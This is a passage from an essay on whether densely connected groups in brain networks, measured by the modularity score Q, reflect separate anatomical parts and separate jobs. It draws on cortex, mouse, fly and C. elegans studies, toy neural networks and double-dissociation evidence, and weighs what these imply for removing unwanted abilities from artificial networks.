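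Here L is the number of edges in the whole graph, lₛ is the number inside group *s*, and dₛ is the sum of the number of edges at each node in the group. The first term is the share of all edges that are inside the group. The second is the share expected there if every edge were cut in half and the halves rejoined at random, so that each node kept its number of edges.

For the two triangles joined by one edge, L is 7, and each triangle has an lₛ of 3 and a dₛ of 7 (2 + 2 + 3). Each contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, which gives the same Q of 0.36 as before. Other groupings give a lower Q. With all six nodes in one group, the share of edges inside groups and the share expected by chance are both 1, so Q is 0. If the node at one end of the joining edge moves to the other group, leaving groups of two and four nodes, Q falls to 0.12.

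If the six nodes were patches of cortex at the back of the head, moving one to the forehead without cutting its edges would leave Q at 0.36, because the formula doesn't include the nodes' locations. The same applies to the typesetters, who are scattered over six towns. A high Q is therefore evidence of anatomical modularity only if something else links connections to location.

### When Q finds groups that aren't there, and misses groups that are

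Q compares one grouping with chance, but the algorithm picks the best of an enormous number of groupings, and the best of so many usually scores higher than chance. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral calculated the size of this effect in random graphs, where every pair of nodes is equally likely to be joined and there are no modules to find.

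One of their examples has 200 nodes and a 2 per cent probability of an edge between any two, which gives about 400 edges. Dividing the nodes at random into seven equal groups would put about 8 edges inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that at least one typically has about 36 edges inside each group. That puts 252 of the 400 edges inside groups, or 63 per cent, compared with the one seventh expected by chance. Q is then about 0.49. Fortunato and Barthélemy report that researchers usually take anything above 0.3 or 0.4 as a clear sign of modules.

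A brain's score therefore means little without results from the same search on comparable random networks. *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* (2016) notes that maximizing Q always produces modules, even in a network that has none. The study therefore shuffled the nodes among the groups 10,000 times and accepted a module only if its contribution to Q was higher than in 99 per cent of the shuffled versions.

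Maximizing Q can also fail to separate groups that are obvious in a drawing. Fortunato and Barthélemy imagined 30 groups of five nodes arranged in a ring. Every node is joined to every other node in its group, and a single edge links each group to the next. The correct division into 30 groups scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into pairs scores 0.888, so an algorithm that maximizes Q will not find the 30 groups.

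The chance term causes this. The ring has 330 edges, and the edge counts of the nodes in each group add up to 22, so the number of edges expected by chance between any two groups is 22 × 22 / 660, or about 0.73. Neighbouring groups have one edge between them, which is more than expected, so merging them raises Q. With 20 groups instead of 30, the expected number would be 1.1, and the correct division would have the higher Q. The result therefore depends on the size of the network, even when the groups themselves stay the same. This is called the *resolution limit*.

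Some versions of Q have an adjustable setting that favours smaller or larger groups. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, showed that adjusting it doesn't solve the problem. A low setting merges small groups, a high setting splits large ones, and a network with both small and large groups may have no setting that avoids both errors. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) notes that real networks usually contain groups of very different sizes.

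The limit is large enough to matter for brain networks. One well-known map of the human cortex has 17,865 connections. If all of them counted equally, maximizing Q could merge two groups of 14 regions each, even if every region were connected to all the others in its group and only one connection ran between the groups.

### Neighbours do connect

Long nerve fibres use more material and take up more room in the skull than short ones, besides needing the extra time and energy that Ngo's commenter mentioned. This favours connections between nearby cells and regions.

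The evidence for a preference for short connections is good at every scale. Using maps of individual neurons in pieces of tissue about a millimetre across, *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure* (2024) found that the probability of a connection between two neurons falls exponentially with distance. It cites the same pattern in *C. elegans*, in cultures of mouse cells and between the cortical areas of mammals. Even between individual neurons, distance doesn't fully determine which ones connect, because parts of two neurons can pass close to each other without forming a synapse.

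In the simulations in *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026), neurons had axons (the fibres that carry signals away from a cell) with average lengths from 0.3 to 3 millimetres. Longer axons weaken the preference for nearby connections, and modularity fell as the axons got longer. At every length, though, modularity was still about twice as high as in randomized networks in which each neuron kept its number of connections.

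In *Influence of Wiring Cost on the Large-Scale Architecture of Human Cortical Connectivity*, Samu, Seth and Nowotny (2014) analysed the map of 17,865 connections among 998 patches of human cortex, each about 1.5 square centimetres, made from diffusion scans of five people. The average connection was 28 millimetres long, compared with 76 when the researchers rewired the map at random. Of the real connections, 62 per cent linked pairs of patches that were among the 17,865 closest. The algorithm found 13 groups, all spatially compact. About one in four pairs of patches within a group had a connection, compared with about one in seventy pairs between groups.

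These numbers are consistent with the idea that neighbouring regions form densely connected groups, but a preference for connecting to neighbours can produce a high Q even in a network without distinct parts. Guimerà and colleagues calculated Q for a ring in which each node is joined only to the node on either side. With 100 nodes, the best division is into ten stretches of ten, which scores 0.8. Shifting every boundary by one node, or by five, gives the same score, so the position of the boundaries is arbitrary. Anatomical modularity requires distinct regions, so connections between nearby tissue are not enough to show that anatomical regions and network modules coincide.

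The worm *C. elegans* is a different kind of exception. *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs* reconstructed neural networks under two constraints, saving wire and keeping the paths between nodes short. In the macaque cortex, the modules largely overlapped with spatial clusters, and the areas that didn't match were near the border between two clusters. For *C. elegans*, a model that only saved wire was less modular than the real network. Many of the worm's neurons are packed into its head, and the rest are spread along its body.

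### Random brains with the same geometry

To test whether a brain is more modular than its geometry alone would make it, one needs to compare it with random networks that also favour short connections. The default chance term in Q doesn't provide this comparison. As *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) explains, it keeps each node's number of connections but ignores distance, so the comparison networks have many more long connections than a brain could support. Almost any network that keeps its connections short will look modular beside them.

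Samu and colleagues made three kinds of random network from their map of the cortex by repeatedly picking two connections and swapping their ends, which left every patch with the same number of connections. In the first kind, they allowed any swap. In the second, they allowed a swap only if no patch ended up with more total wire than it has in the real cortex. In the third, they allowed only swaps that shortened the wiring.

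| Network | Average connection length | Q | Connections shared with the real cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, any length | 76.0 mm | 0.087 | 5% |
| Random, wiring length as in the cortex | 27.5 mm | 0.477 | 49% |
| Real cortex | 27.6 mm | 0.558 | 100% |
| Random, shortened wiring | 19.4 mm | 0.567 | 67% |

The value in the first row is far below the 0.49 of Guimerà's random graph because this network is denser, with about 36 connections per node instead of 4. This makes it harder to find a division that scores well by chance.

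The cortex's modularity score is 0.47 higher than that of the unconstrained random networks. Networks with the same amount of wire as the cortex but otherwise random connections score 0.39 higher than the unconstrained ones. On this measure, geometry alone accounts for about 83 per cent of the cortex's extra modularity. The remainder is small but statistically significant, and the researchers found much the same pattern in a coarser map of 66 regions.

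Incomplete shuffling is probably not the only reason the length-matched networks score well, even though half of their connections are also in the real cortex. Samu and colleagues checked this and found that two of these networks share about as many connections with each other as either shares with the cortex. The overlap seems to come mainly from the length constraint, because there are only so many ways to connect 998 patches with that little wire.

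In the last two rows of the table, networks that have lost most of their long connections are no more modular than the cortex, which has kept them. Long connections placed at random lower Q, as the second row shows, so the cortex's long connections must be arranged in a way that largely preserves the groups. Samu and colleagues take this as a sign that the modules matter for function. They may be right, but they reached that reading by elimination. The comparison shows that wiring length doesn't explain the last part of the score, but growth or evolutionary history might explain it.

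The 83 per cent is probably too high, however, because diffusion tractography loses long connections more often than short ones. The program follows a fibre bundle step by step, and small errors add up along the way. Trinkle, Foxley and colleagues (2021), in *The role of spatial embedding in mouse brain networks*, measured the effect in mice, where tracers provide a better standard. They used a method that Roberts, Perry and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of geometry to the human connectome*, had developed for human brains. The method fits a curve to how connections weaken with distance, removes that trend, shuffles what is left and puts the trend back. It then restores each region's total connection strength, leaving everything else about the network random.

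The modules in the scans closely resembled those in the random networks made from the same scans. The modules in the tracer data only modestly resembled those in their random networks, and were less compact in space. At long distances the scans underestimated the relative strength of connections, in some cases by a factor of about a hundred. Trinkle and colleagues expect a similar bias in human data, but this can't be checked with tracers because they can't be injected into living people. The tracer network also has weaknesses, since it comes from a model that fills in the gaps between injections. Roberts and colleagues concluded from human scans that geometry makes "a major, but not definitive, contribution" to the layout of the network. If Trinkle and colleagues are right about the bias, the true contribution is smaller than the scans suggest.

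### The same score from different groups

A random network could match the brain's Q exactly and still group different regions together, in which case its geometry would not explain the brain's modules. Rubinov (2016), in *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes*, therefore compared which regions were grouped together. The study used a tracer map of 112 mouse brain areas and a map of 49 fruit fly brain areas built from images of about 13,000 single neurons. It measured agreement with normalized mutual information, which is 1 if two divisions are identical and 0 if they are as different as possible.

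Random networks in which each area had a realistic wiring cost scored 0.43 for the mouse and 0.48 for the fly. A model that used the real modules as an input scored 0.84, which is in practice the ceiling because random samples vary. Realistic wiring costs alone therefore achieve about half of the highest practical score. Rubinov calls these costs an insufficient determinant of how the modules are organized.

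Networks with the least possible wiring did better, at 0.68 and 0.62, even though they are less realistic. Real brains use a good deal of wire for long connections, and a random network with the same amount of wire puts those connections in the wrong places, which blurs the groups. Location is a good guide to wiring where a part of the brain sticks out. The networks with the least wiring were best at recovering modules at the edge of the brain, such as the mouse's cerebellum and the fly's optic lobe, and worst at recovering modules that are intertwined in the middle, such as the mouse's olfactory and hippocampal ones.

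Rubinov's result and Samu's are compatible because geometry explains most of the modularity score but a smaller part of which regions belong together. Samu and colleagues also checked which regions belonged to each human module. On an index from 0 to 1, the length-matched networks scored 0.20 for reproducing these groupings, and the unconstrained networks scored 0.007. The index is useful for ranking the networks, but it isn't a percentage of overlap.

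*Coming up short* (Oldham, Fornito and Ball, 2025) found that the models of brain wiring it tested missed most long connections. The models grow a human brain network one connection at a time, with a penalty for distance and, in most cases, a bonus for joining regions that are alike in some respect, such as the genes they express. They recovered 50 to 85 per cent of the real connections shorter than 30 millimetres, but at most 9 per cent of those longer than 90 millimetres. On summary statistics, however, the best models matched the real network as closely as a copy of it with just 64 connections rewired and 97 per cent left intact, even though those models had recovered at most 44 per cent of the connections.

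Geometry may still explain more than distance does. *Geometric constraints on the architecture of mammalian cortical connectomes* (Francis Normand, Alex Fornito and James Pang, *Cell*, 2026) treats the cortex as a continuous sheet that has natural patterns of vibration, like a drum. Its model favours connections between places that help to excite these patterns, and those places can be far apart. In people, chimpanzees, macaques, marmosets and mice, the model reproduced the features of real networks better than existing approaches. According to Monash University's *How the brain's physical shape guides its internal wiring*, it also predicts where the connections run as well as their overall statistics. If this holds up, the shape of the brain explains some of what Samu and Rubinov left unexplained. That would not help anyone infer wiring from nearness, because a region's connections would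 depend on the shape of the whole cortex.

Anyone who cites the brain as a precedent for artificial networks needs to consider why its densely connected groups have few connections to the rest of the brain, though someone who only wants to cut such a group out does not. If most of the brain's extra modularity comes from keeping its wiring short, then an artificial network lacks the main known cause of that modularity unless its designers penalize long connections.

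### Groups that are scattered across the brain

The default mode network is the standard example of a group whose members are far apart. Its main regions lie on the brain's midline, at the front and further back, and on the sides towards the rear. Their activity rises and falls together when a person rests, and researchers have linked them to thinking about oneself, understanding other people and remembering one's own past. They form a group in a graph of functional connectivity, even though they are physically separate patches with other systems in between.

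Mice have a counterpart to this network, which Rubinov could compare with the physical pathways. The default mode areas did not fit into any of the modules, because their connections were spread too widely across the brain. They are hubs, which connect strongly to one another and to areas in many modules. So a group that is clear from correlations may not be a module in the wiring, and a researcher using either graph would not find it in a single place.

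Long pathways help distant regions act together. *Unifying Brain Geometry and Connectivity* (Deco, 2025) reports that a model of the brain needs rare long-range connections, as well as the rule that connections thin out with distance, to capture how activity is organized at rest and during tasks.

Some researchers have therefore changed the chance term in Q to account for nearby regions being more likely to connect, so that Q counts only connections that distance does not predict. *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* did this for physical pathways, to shift attention from modules held together by short connections to those held together by long ones, which use more resources. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* describes a similar analysis of correlations, which produced groups that generally did not match those earlier researchers had drawn.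 Which version of Q is better depends on the question. The ordinary version counts every connection, so it suits measuring how separate a group is. The adjusted version is more useful for finding groups that need an explanation other than closeness, but it discards most of the evidence that neighboring regions connect to each other.

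## Do densely connected groups do separate jobs?

Ngo's plan to find the module behind an unwanted trait and set its weights to zero works only if that module has a job of its own. There is reason to expect this of densely connected groups. Betzel explains that a key feature of a network's modules is their near-autonomy, which lets them develop specialized functions. So if a stroke damages one module, the patient should lose that module's functions and keep the rest.

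The explanation leaves open how few outside connections a group must have to count as nearly autonomous. A group with only a tenth of its possible outside connections may still receive enough signals to do its neighbours' jobs in addition to its own. Researchers can test this in an artificial network by changing the number of connections between two groups and training the network again, but they can't rewire a brain and have it develop a second time.

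### Two digits and one shared bit

Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman of Imperial College London studied this question in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, published in *Nature Communications* in January 2025. Their network has two modules of 25 neurons each. Every neuron sends signals to every neuron in its own module, including itself, which makes 625 internal connections per module. Another 625 connections could run from each module to the other. Béna and Goodman trained networks with different fractions *p* of these, from 1 (all of them) down to 1/625 (a single connection each way).

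Each module receives a picture of a different handwritten digit. The network has to name the first digit if both are odd or both are even, and the second digit otherwise. The most efficient solution is for each module to read its own digit and send the other module one bit indicating whether it is odd or even. But the network can also solve the task in other ways, such as having one module work out both digits.

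After training, Béna and Goodman measured in three ways how far the modules had divided the work:

1. *Probing.* They trained a new network to read each digit from the activity of one module alone. If it can read only that module's own digit, the module carries little information about the other.
2. *Ablation.* They trained a readout on both modules together, switched one module off, and checked which digit the readout could no longer name.
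3. *Correlation.* They compared a module's activity in pairs of trials where one digit stayed the same and the other changed. A specialized module should be in much the same state whenever its own digit is the same.

Ablation comes closest to testing functional modularity. But even this test uses a new readout, so it shows which information is lost when a module is removed, not which part of the original task fails.

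They rescaled each measure so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect link between a module and a digit. A module's score is its link to the first digit minus its link to the second, and the network's score is half the difference between the two modules' scores. A network scores 1 if each module handles a different digit and nothing else. If each module has a link of 0.9 to its own digit and 0.7 to the other, the network scores only 0.2, even though each module is strongly linked to its own digit.

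Q is easy to calculate for this network. For every connection inside the modules there are *p* connections between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). Chance would put half of them there. This gives

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which cannot exceed 0.5, because there are only two groups.

| Fraction of possible connections between modules (*p*) | Connections each way | Q |
|---|---|---|
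| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 312 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

On all three measures, specialization was weak even where Q exceeded 0.4, and it rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. The third row of the table suggests why. A network with a Q of 0.41 has 91 per cent of its connections inside the modules, but it still has about 62 connections each way between them for a message that needs only one. Training rewards correct answers, and it gives a module no reason to discard the information it receives about the other digit.

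Q also stays the same when the network grows at a fixed *p*, but the number of connections between modules rises. With 100 neurons per module, a *p* of 0.1 still gives a Q of 0.41, with 1,000 connections each way. Béna and Goodman used modules of that size in a 2021 preprint, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, with partly different measures. Two of the preprint's three measures began to rise only above a Q of 0.49, which leaves fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections each way. The third began to rise earlier, but rose little until Q reached about 0.4. Béna and Goodman concluded that a network with a Q of 0.35 may have little or no specialization.

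The maximum score depends on the number of groups. It is 0.5 for two equal groups and 0.92 for thirteen, the number that Samu and colleagues found in the human cortex, so the cortex's higher score of 0.558 doesn't show that its groups are more separate. Judging by how often patches connected within and between those groups, roughly 60 per cent of the cortex's connections lie inside a group. That share is much lower than in toy modules that barely specialized.

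### What made the modules specialize

Béna and Goodman then varied most of the other features of the set-up, and several of them mattered as much as the connections did.

Specialization depended partly on how closely the two inputs were related. When the two digits were usually the same, specialization disappeared, because a module's own digit provided most of the information about the other. Related inputs are normal outside the laboratory. For example, a picture of a horse is more likely to have a green background than a picture of a car. When the researchers replaced the digits with letters and drew each module's letters from a different set, the modules specialized more, because learning to recognize one set of letters is less help in recognizing the other.

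Networks also specialized much more when they had fewer neurons in each module or fewer connections between modules. When each module received only its own digit, specialization depended mainly on the number of connections between modules. When both modules received both digits, specialization was much weaker and depended mainly on module size, and the modules divided the work only when each was too small to read both digits alone.

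The arrangement of the outputs also affected specialization, though less obviously. In the main experiment each module had its own output, and the more confident module gave the network's answer. These networks often ended up with one module making most of the decisions. It needed both digits to do that, so it scored low on specialization. Networks in which both modules fed a single output specialized more. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that one module deciding while the other supplies context is also a division of labour, which their measures don't detect. A low score therefore means that the modules did not divide the work by digit, but they may have divided it some other way.

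Specialization also changed within a single trial. In networks with many connections between the modules, it dropped as soon as the modules began to exchange signals. It then stayed level if the pictures were clear and unchanging, but kept falling if they were noisy, because every time step brought new information worth sending. In another version, the two pictures appeared at random moments, and a module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialize in the other module's digit. A researcher who tested it at that moment would have given it the wrong label. Simon had made a similar point about his building, where the rooms were independent over an afternoon but not over a week.

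This is a toy model, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge its limits. They used one learning rule and very small networks, measured structure with Q, which may not be the best measure, and looked for functions only in the two modules they had built. They also mention the objection that such a simple set-up may prevent specialization from appearing. A single counterexample can show that dense wiring does not guarantee specialization, but not how often the two occur together.

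That objection is fair, and a defender of the argument from brains could add that brains have many of the features that encouraged specialization in the toy network. The eyes and ears receive very different inputs, and neurons and long fibres take a lot of energy to maintain. So densely connected groups in the brain may well specialize.

### Brain regions that are active together

Human brain scans give this view some support. Researchers can compare groups of regions whose activity rises and falls together at rest with groups that become active together during tasks.

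Smith, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *Correspondence of the brain's functional architecture during activation and rest*, did this on a large scale. They scanned 36 people at rest and took the results of published experiments on nearly 30,000 people from the BrainMap database. An algorithm divided each dataset into 20 patterns of regions that vary together. Ten patterns from the resting scans clearly matched ten from the experiments, with an average spatial correlation of 0.53. The others were noise or hard to interpret.

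Many of the matched patterns have an obvious job. One covers the auditory cortex and is associated with tasks that involve hearing and speech, and another covers the sensorimotor cortex and is associated with movement and touch. But a pattern at the front of the brain, labelled "executive control", is associated with several kinds of thinking and also with emotion, pain and the suppression of actions. It is hard to infer a single job from that list. In *Functional Specialization and Flexibility in Human Association Cortex*, Yeo, Krienen and colleagues (2014) found a similar mixture across 10,449 experiments, with frontal and parietal regions ranging from highly specialized to highly flexible.

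*Cognitive relevance of the community structure of the human brain* (Crossley, Mechelli and Vértes, 2013) compared a network of regions that are active together during tasks with one from 27 people at rest. The two networks were similar in many respects, though some of the hubs were in different places.

In *The modular and integrative functional architecture of the human brain*, Bertolero, Yeo and D'Esposito (2015) also asked whether the groups work independently. They identified the groups from resting scans of 24 people and used a statistical model to extract "cognitive components" from 9,208 experiments on 77 kinds of task. On the scale Rubinov used for wiring, where 1 means two divisions are identical, the agreement between groups and components was 0.41 to 0.60, depending on how the researchers divided the brain into regions. This is a good match, because one person's groups agreed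 with the average person's at only 0.41.

Bertolero and colleagues reasoned that if groups are independent, a region inside one of them should not have to work harder when a task also involves other groups. They found that as tasks engaged more components, activity did not increase in regions that connect mostly within their own group, but it did in *connector nodes*, regions whose connections are spread over many groups. They conclude that each group carries out a discrete function fairly autonomously, while the connector nodes handle the coordination.

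The evidence here is stronger for specialization than for autonomy, because a region can be no more active than usual and still depend on input from other regions. The match between the model's components and the densely connected groups is also partly circular. The model inferred its components from the tasks and the brain activity that accompanied them, not from an independent list of mental abilities, so regions that are often active together tend to fall into the same component. The same regions also vary together at rest, which is encouraging, but the match is still partly between two kinds of joint activity.

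Mattar, Cole and colleagues (2015), in *A Functional Cartography of Cognitive Systems*, tested whether groups of brain regions defined at rest stay together while people work. Their volunteers performed 64 related tasks made by recombining 12 rules. Two regions from the same resting group fell into the same group during a task 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 59 per cent when regions were assigned to groups at random. The difference is statistically significant but small. One group, which researchers associate with attention, held together no better than a random set of regions, and a group associated with memory was separate at rest but mixed with other groups during the tasks. Mattar and colleagues measured correlations during the tasks rather than how active each region was, so their results show that the groups persist to some extent, but not what the groups do.

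The overall map of correlations changes less between rest and task than this might suggest. *An atlas of trait associations* reports a correlation of 0.75 between the average resting map and the average task map in the UK Biobank, a very large health study, and 0.78 in another data set.

In all these comparisons, the resting groups come from correlations in activity. A group can be clear in such correlations but absent from the wiring, as the default mode network was. The human evidence therefore supports inferring specialization from correlated activity, whereas the arguments about AI usually start from the connections.

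### A worm with two maps

The best evidence about the connections themselves comes from the worm *C. elegans*, because researchers have mapped all its wiring and can activate its neurons one at a time. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to switch on single neurons in the heads of 113 worms and recorded which other neurons responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 6 per cent of these pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough for the pair to count as functionally connected.

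Directly wired neurons were more likely to respond to each other, and the chance of a response fell as the number of steps between two neurons rose. But a large share of directly wired pairs did not respond. A simulation of the worm's nervous system based on the wiring predicted the strength of each neuron's response less accurately than guessing the average response for every pair. This is partly because neurons can also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they aren't wired to. In mutant worms that largely lack this kind of signalling, the wiring predicted responses somewhat better, though still poorly.

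The wiring is still informative. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, members of the same laboratory later trained a model on some of the measured responses to predict the rest. It did well when they restricted it to the worm's real connections and poorly when they scrambled them. The head of the laboratory, Andrew Leifer, said that "most signaling is happening along the wires". But the routes are complicated. For example, a neuron may excite a neighbour that then silences it, which a count of connections would not show.

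In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024), the laboratory also compared the groups in the two maps. An algorithm divided the same 188 head neurons into groups twice, once by their wiring and once by which neurons responded to which. It found 20 groups in the wiring and 6 in the signals. The two divisions scored 0.105 for agreement, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. The difference in the number of groups doesn't explain the low score, which fell almost to zero when the researchers forced both divisions to have the same number. One wiring group of 13 neurons had members in five of the six signalling groups.

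The algorithm groups neurons that have similar patterns of connections, so its groups need not be densely connected inside. But for 70 per cent of the pairs of groups in each map, both groups had denser connections inside than between them. The signalling map has gaps and biases, because the experimenters activated some neurons more often than others and will have missed weak responses. Dvali and colleagues repeated the comparison with stricter and looser criteria for what counts as a connection, and the wiring map still had more groups than the signalling map.

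This mismatch undermines the reason for expecting the wiring groups to have separate jobs. Betzel's explanation relies on signals staying mostly inside a group, and in the worm they often don't. The mismatch doesn't prove that the groups lack jobs of their own, because a map of signals doesn't show what each group does. Some of the wiring groups probably do have their own job. None had a surplus of more than one of the three main types of neuron (sensory neurons, motor neurons and the interneurons between them), and the same was true of the signalling groups.

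A coarser analysis found even less order. *Modular structure in C. elegans neural network* (2019) covered only the worm's electrical connections, which are a small part of its wiring, and found three groups with a Q of 0.44. The groups matched neither the three types of neuron nor the clumps of neuron cell bodies.

Nobody has a comparable map for a human brain, where the groups are much larger and signals between individual neurons may average out. Unlike the worm, artificial networks have no drifting chemicals, and every connection has a known strength and sign. But their signals still pass through many steps, so a group of units can have strong effects far outside the group.

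### When few connections are few enough

One group in the worm appears on both maps. The pharynx, the muscular tube through which the worm feeds, has 20 neurons of its own, which form a single wiring group. Fifteen of them also belong to a signalling group of 17. The pharyngeal neurons have only two connections to the rest of the nervous system, and biologists have long thought that they control the pumping of food largely by themselves.

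Two connections are few in number as well as a small share of the total, and the toy modules also specialized strongly only when a handful of connections remained between them. Q measures only the share, so a researcher also needs to know how many connections run between groups, and how much information the task requires them to carry, to tell whether a group is isolated enough to have developed its own job.

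A high Q alone is therefore weak evidence that a group does a separate job, though it is a reasonable way to choose where to look. The evidence is much stronger if very few signals pass between the group and other groups by any route. It is stronger still if the group has its own inputs, its task has little in common with its neighbours' tasks, and it is too small to also do their work. The auditory cortex at least has its own inputs, which may be why its job is so much easier to name than that of the "executive control" regions. Deception and planning, the kinds of ability Ngo hoped to locate, draw on many sorts of information at once, so wiring is likely to be a poorer guide to them.

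The pharynx also shows that a group's separate job is little evidence of whether the system can do without it. Its neurons have only two wired connections to the other groups, but they had many more links in the signalling map. They mostly sent signals out, possibly carrying information about food to the rest of the worm. Other parts of the worm may therefore rely on these neurons despite their distinct job and few wired connections, just as others may rely on the typesetters.

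## Does the selective loss of one ability reveal a separate, encapsulated component?

A wiring diagram can suggest that an ability has its own machinery, and a brain injury can test whether it does. Mahowald and colleagues started from cases such as global aphasia, in which people lose language but can still play chess. Such cases are evidence about whether the brain has a separate component for the lost ability, but not about whether that component works only from its own information.

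### Two patients with opposite losses

The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. Davies's *Double Dissociation* describes an early example from the study of memory, which involved two patients. Surgeons had removed parts of the medial temporal lobe from both sides of one patient's brain. This patient, known as HM, could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but his short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat six digits in order or five in reverse. His case proved little by itself. Psychologists in the 1960s believed that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needed everything that short-term memory needed and something more. HM might have lost only what long-term memory needed in addition.

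KF, who had a severe injury to the left parietal lobe, had the opposite problem. When he heard two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he performed normally on a test of long-term memory for word pairs. The accepted model ruled this out because it required new memories to pass through the short-term store, which barely worked in KF. When Elizabeth Warrington first described the case to her fellow neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, he told her it was theoretically impossible. Psychologists then began to favour models in which information has a second route into long-term memory.

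Inferring separate components from these patients requires two assumptions. The first is that damage may impair or destroy components but doesn't create new ones or reorganize the rest. The second is that all healthy people have the same components, so that two patients can be evidence about one architecture. If both are true, HM lost something that long-term memory needs and digit span does not, and KF lost something that digit span needs and long-term memory does not.

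### Why the scores have to cross over

One patient is not enough to show that a component is separate, because tasks differ in difficulty. Rare words are harder to read than common ones, so a patient who can read only common words has probably not lost a component for rare words. When damage reduces the capacity of a single system, the more demanding task suffers first. Psychologists call this a *resource artefact*.

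Shallice showed that two patients with opposite problems do not necessarily rule out a single system. Suppose one system performs two tasks. Performance on the first holds up well under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on the second declines steadily. A patient with mild damage might score 95 per cent on the first task and 70 on the second, while a patient with severe damage might score 10 and 30. Each patient is better at a different task because the same system is more damaged in the second patient.

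The second patient is also worse at both tasks, which reveals the artefact. If more damage never improves performance, the less damaged of two patients with the same damaged system must do at least as well on every task. Shallice therefore recommended comparing the patients with each other as well as comparing each patient's two scores. Patient A should do better than patient B on one task and worse on the other. HM and KF meet this criterion, because HM could repeat more digits and KF could learn more.

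A double dissociation, in which each of two patients outperforms the other on one of two tasks, rules out a single system with one kind of capacity, but it doesn't show that each task has its own component. Shallice gave the example of two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other does the reverse. Yet the cells that handle the two positions belong to one continuous sheet, not to two separate components. A double dissociation can also occur when both tasks use the same two components but depend on them to different extents.

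### A network that could lose either kind of word

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, demonstrated this last possibility in an artificial network whose construction was fully known. Plaut and Shallice had described the network two years earlier. It reads 40 short words aloud by way of their meanings. Half the words are concrete and half are abstract, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". Each word's meaning is a list of the features that apply to it, out of 98 features such as "has legs", "is brown" and "relates to money". Concrete words have 18.2 features on average, and abstract words have 4.7.

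A word's letters activate 10 intermediate units, which activate the units for meaning. This direct pathway produces a rough version of the meaning. The meaning units also exchange signals with 10 clean-up units, and over several rounds this loop moves the rough version towards the exact meaning of a word the network has learned. A second network of similar design then converts the meaning into sounds.

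Plaut and Shallice removed connections at random, 50 times for each location and amount of damage, and counted how many words the network still read correctly.

| Connections removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 20% of those from intermediate units to meaning | 28.2% | 10.0% |
| 20% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 78.9% | 78.8% |
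| 70% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |
| 70% of those from clean-up units to meaning | 12.2% | 21.6% |

Damage to the direct pathway impaired the reading of abstract words more, and severe damage to the clean-up loop impaired the reading of concrete words more. The first and fourth rows also cross over as Shallice required, since the first network reads more concrete words than the fourth and fewer abstract ones. Real patients show similar patterns. Patient PW read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract words, while patient CAV read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. A neuropsychologist who saw only these scores might well conclude that separate components handle concrete and abstract words.

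The network has no separate components for concrete and abstract words. Every word passes through both the direct pathway and the clean-up loop, but abstract words have too few features to engage the loop strongly. A concrete word switches most of the clean-up units fully on or off, while an abstract word leaves many of them close to halfway. Abstract words therefore depend mainly on the direct pathway. If that pathway is damaged, the loop can still correct the output for many concrete words but few abstract ones. If the loop is badly damaged, the network can still read many abstract words through the direct pathway, but it fails on most concrete ones.

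The same thing could happen at the publishing company if every book went first to an editor and then to a fact-checker. Novels need mostly editing, while atlases need mostly fact-checking. If most of the editors fell ill, the novels would suffer more, and if most of the fact-checkers did, the atlases would. Someone who saw only the finished books might wrongly infer that the company had separate departments for novels and atlases.

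Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, accepts Plaut's result but thinks the dispute is about the word "module". The damage was in two different places, and those places contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so one could say that the double dissociation did reveal two parts. This is a fair point, but one part produces a rough answer and the other refines it, whereas the scores suggest that one handles concrete words and the other abstract words. Misreading the division in this way is a serious mistake for anyone who hopes to remove an ability. The damage in the first row of the table was meant to represent a selective loss of abstract words, but the network also lost almost half of its concrete words.

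Bullinaria also warns that double dissociations can be accidents of small networks. If a network has few units, losing one that is especially important for some words can look like a selective deficit. Bullinaria and Nick Chater had earlier found that such effects disappeared in larger networks that spread each task over many units. These networks showed a dissociation in only one direction, losing irregular items before regular ones. Plaut's network is small, but the figures in the table are averages over 50 random lesions, and the difference in features explains them, so the accidental loss of one important unit is unlikely to be the cause.

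In a simpler network, the parts were less clearly specialised. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, removed the intermediate and clean-up units, so that letters connected directly to meanings and the meaning units connected to one another. They trained 10 copies from different starting points and damaged each in 10 ways, giving 100 simulated patients. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some simulated patients had more trouble with concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units hurt concrete words almost exclusively.

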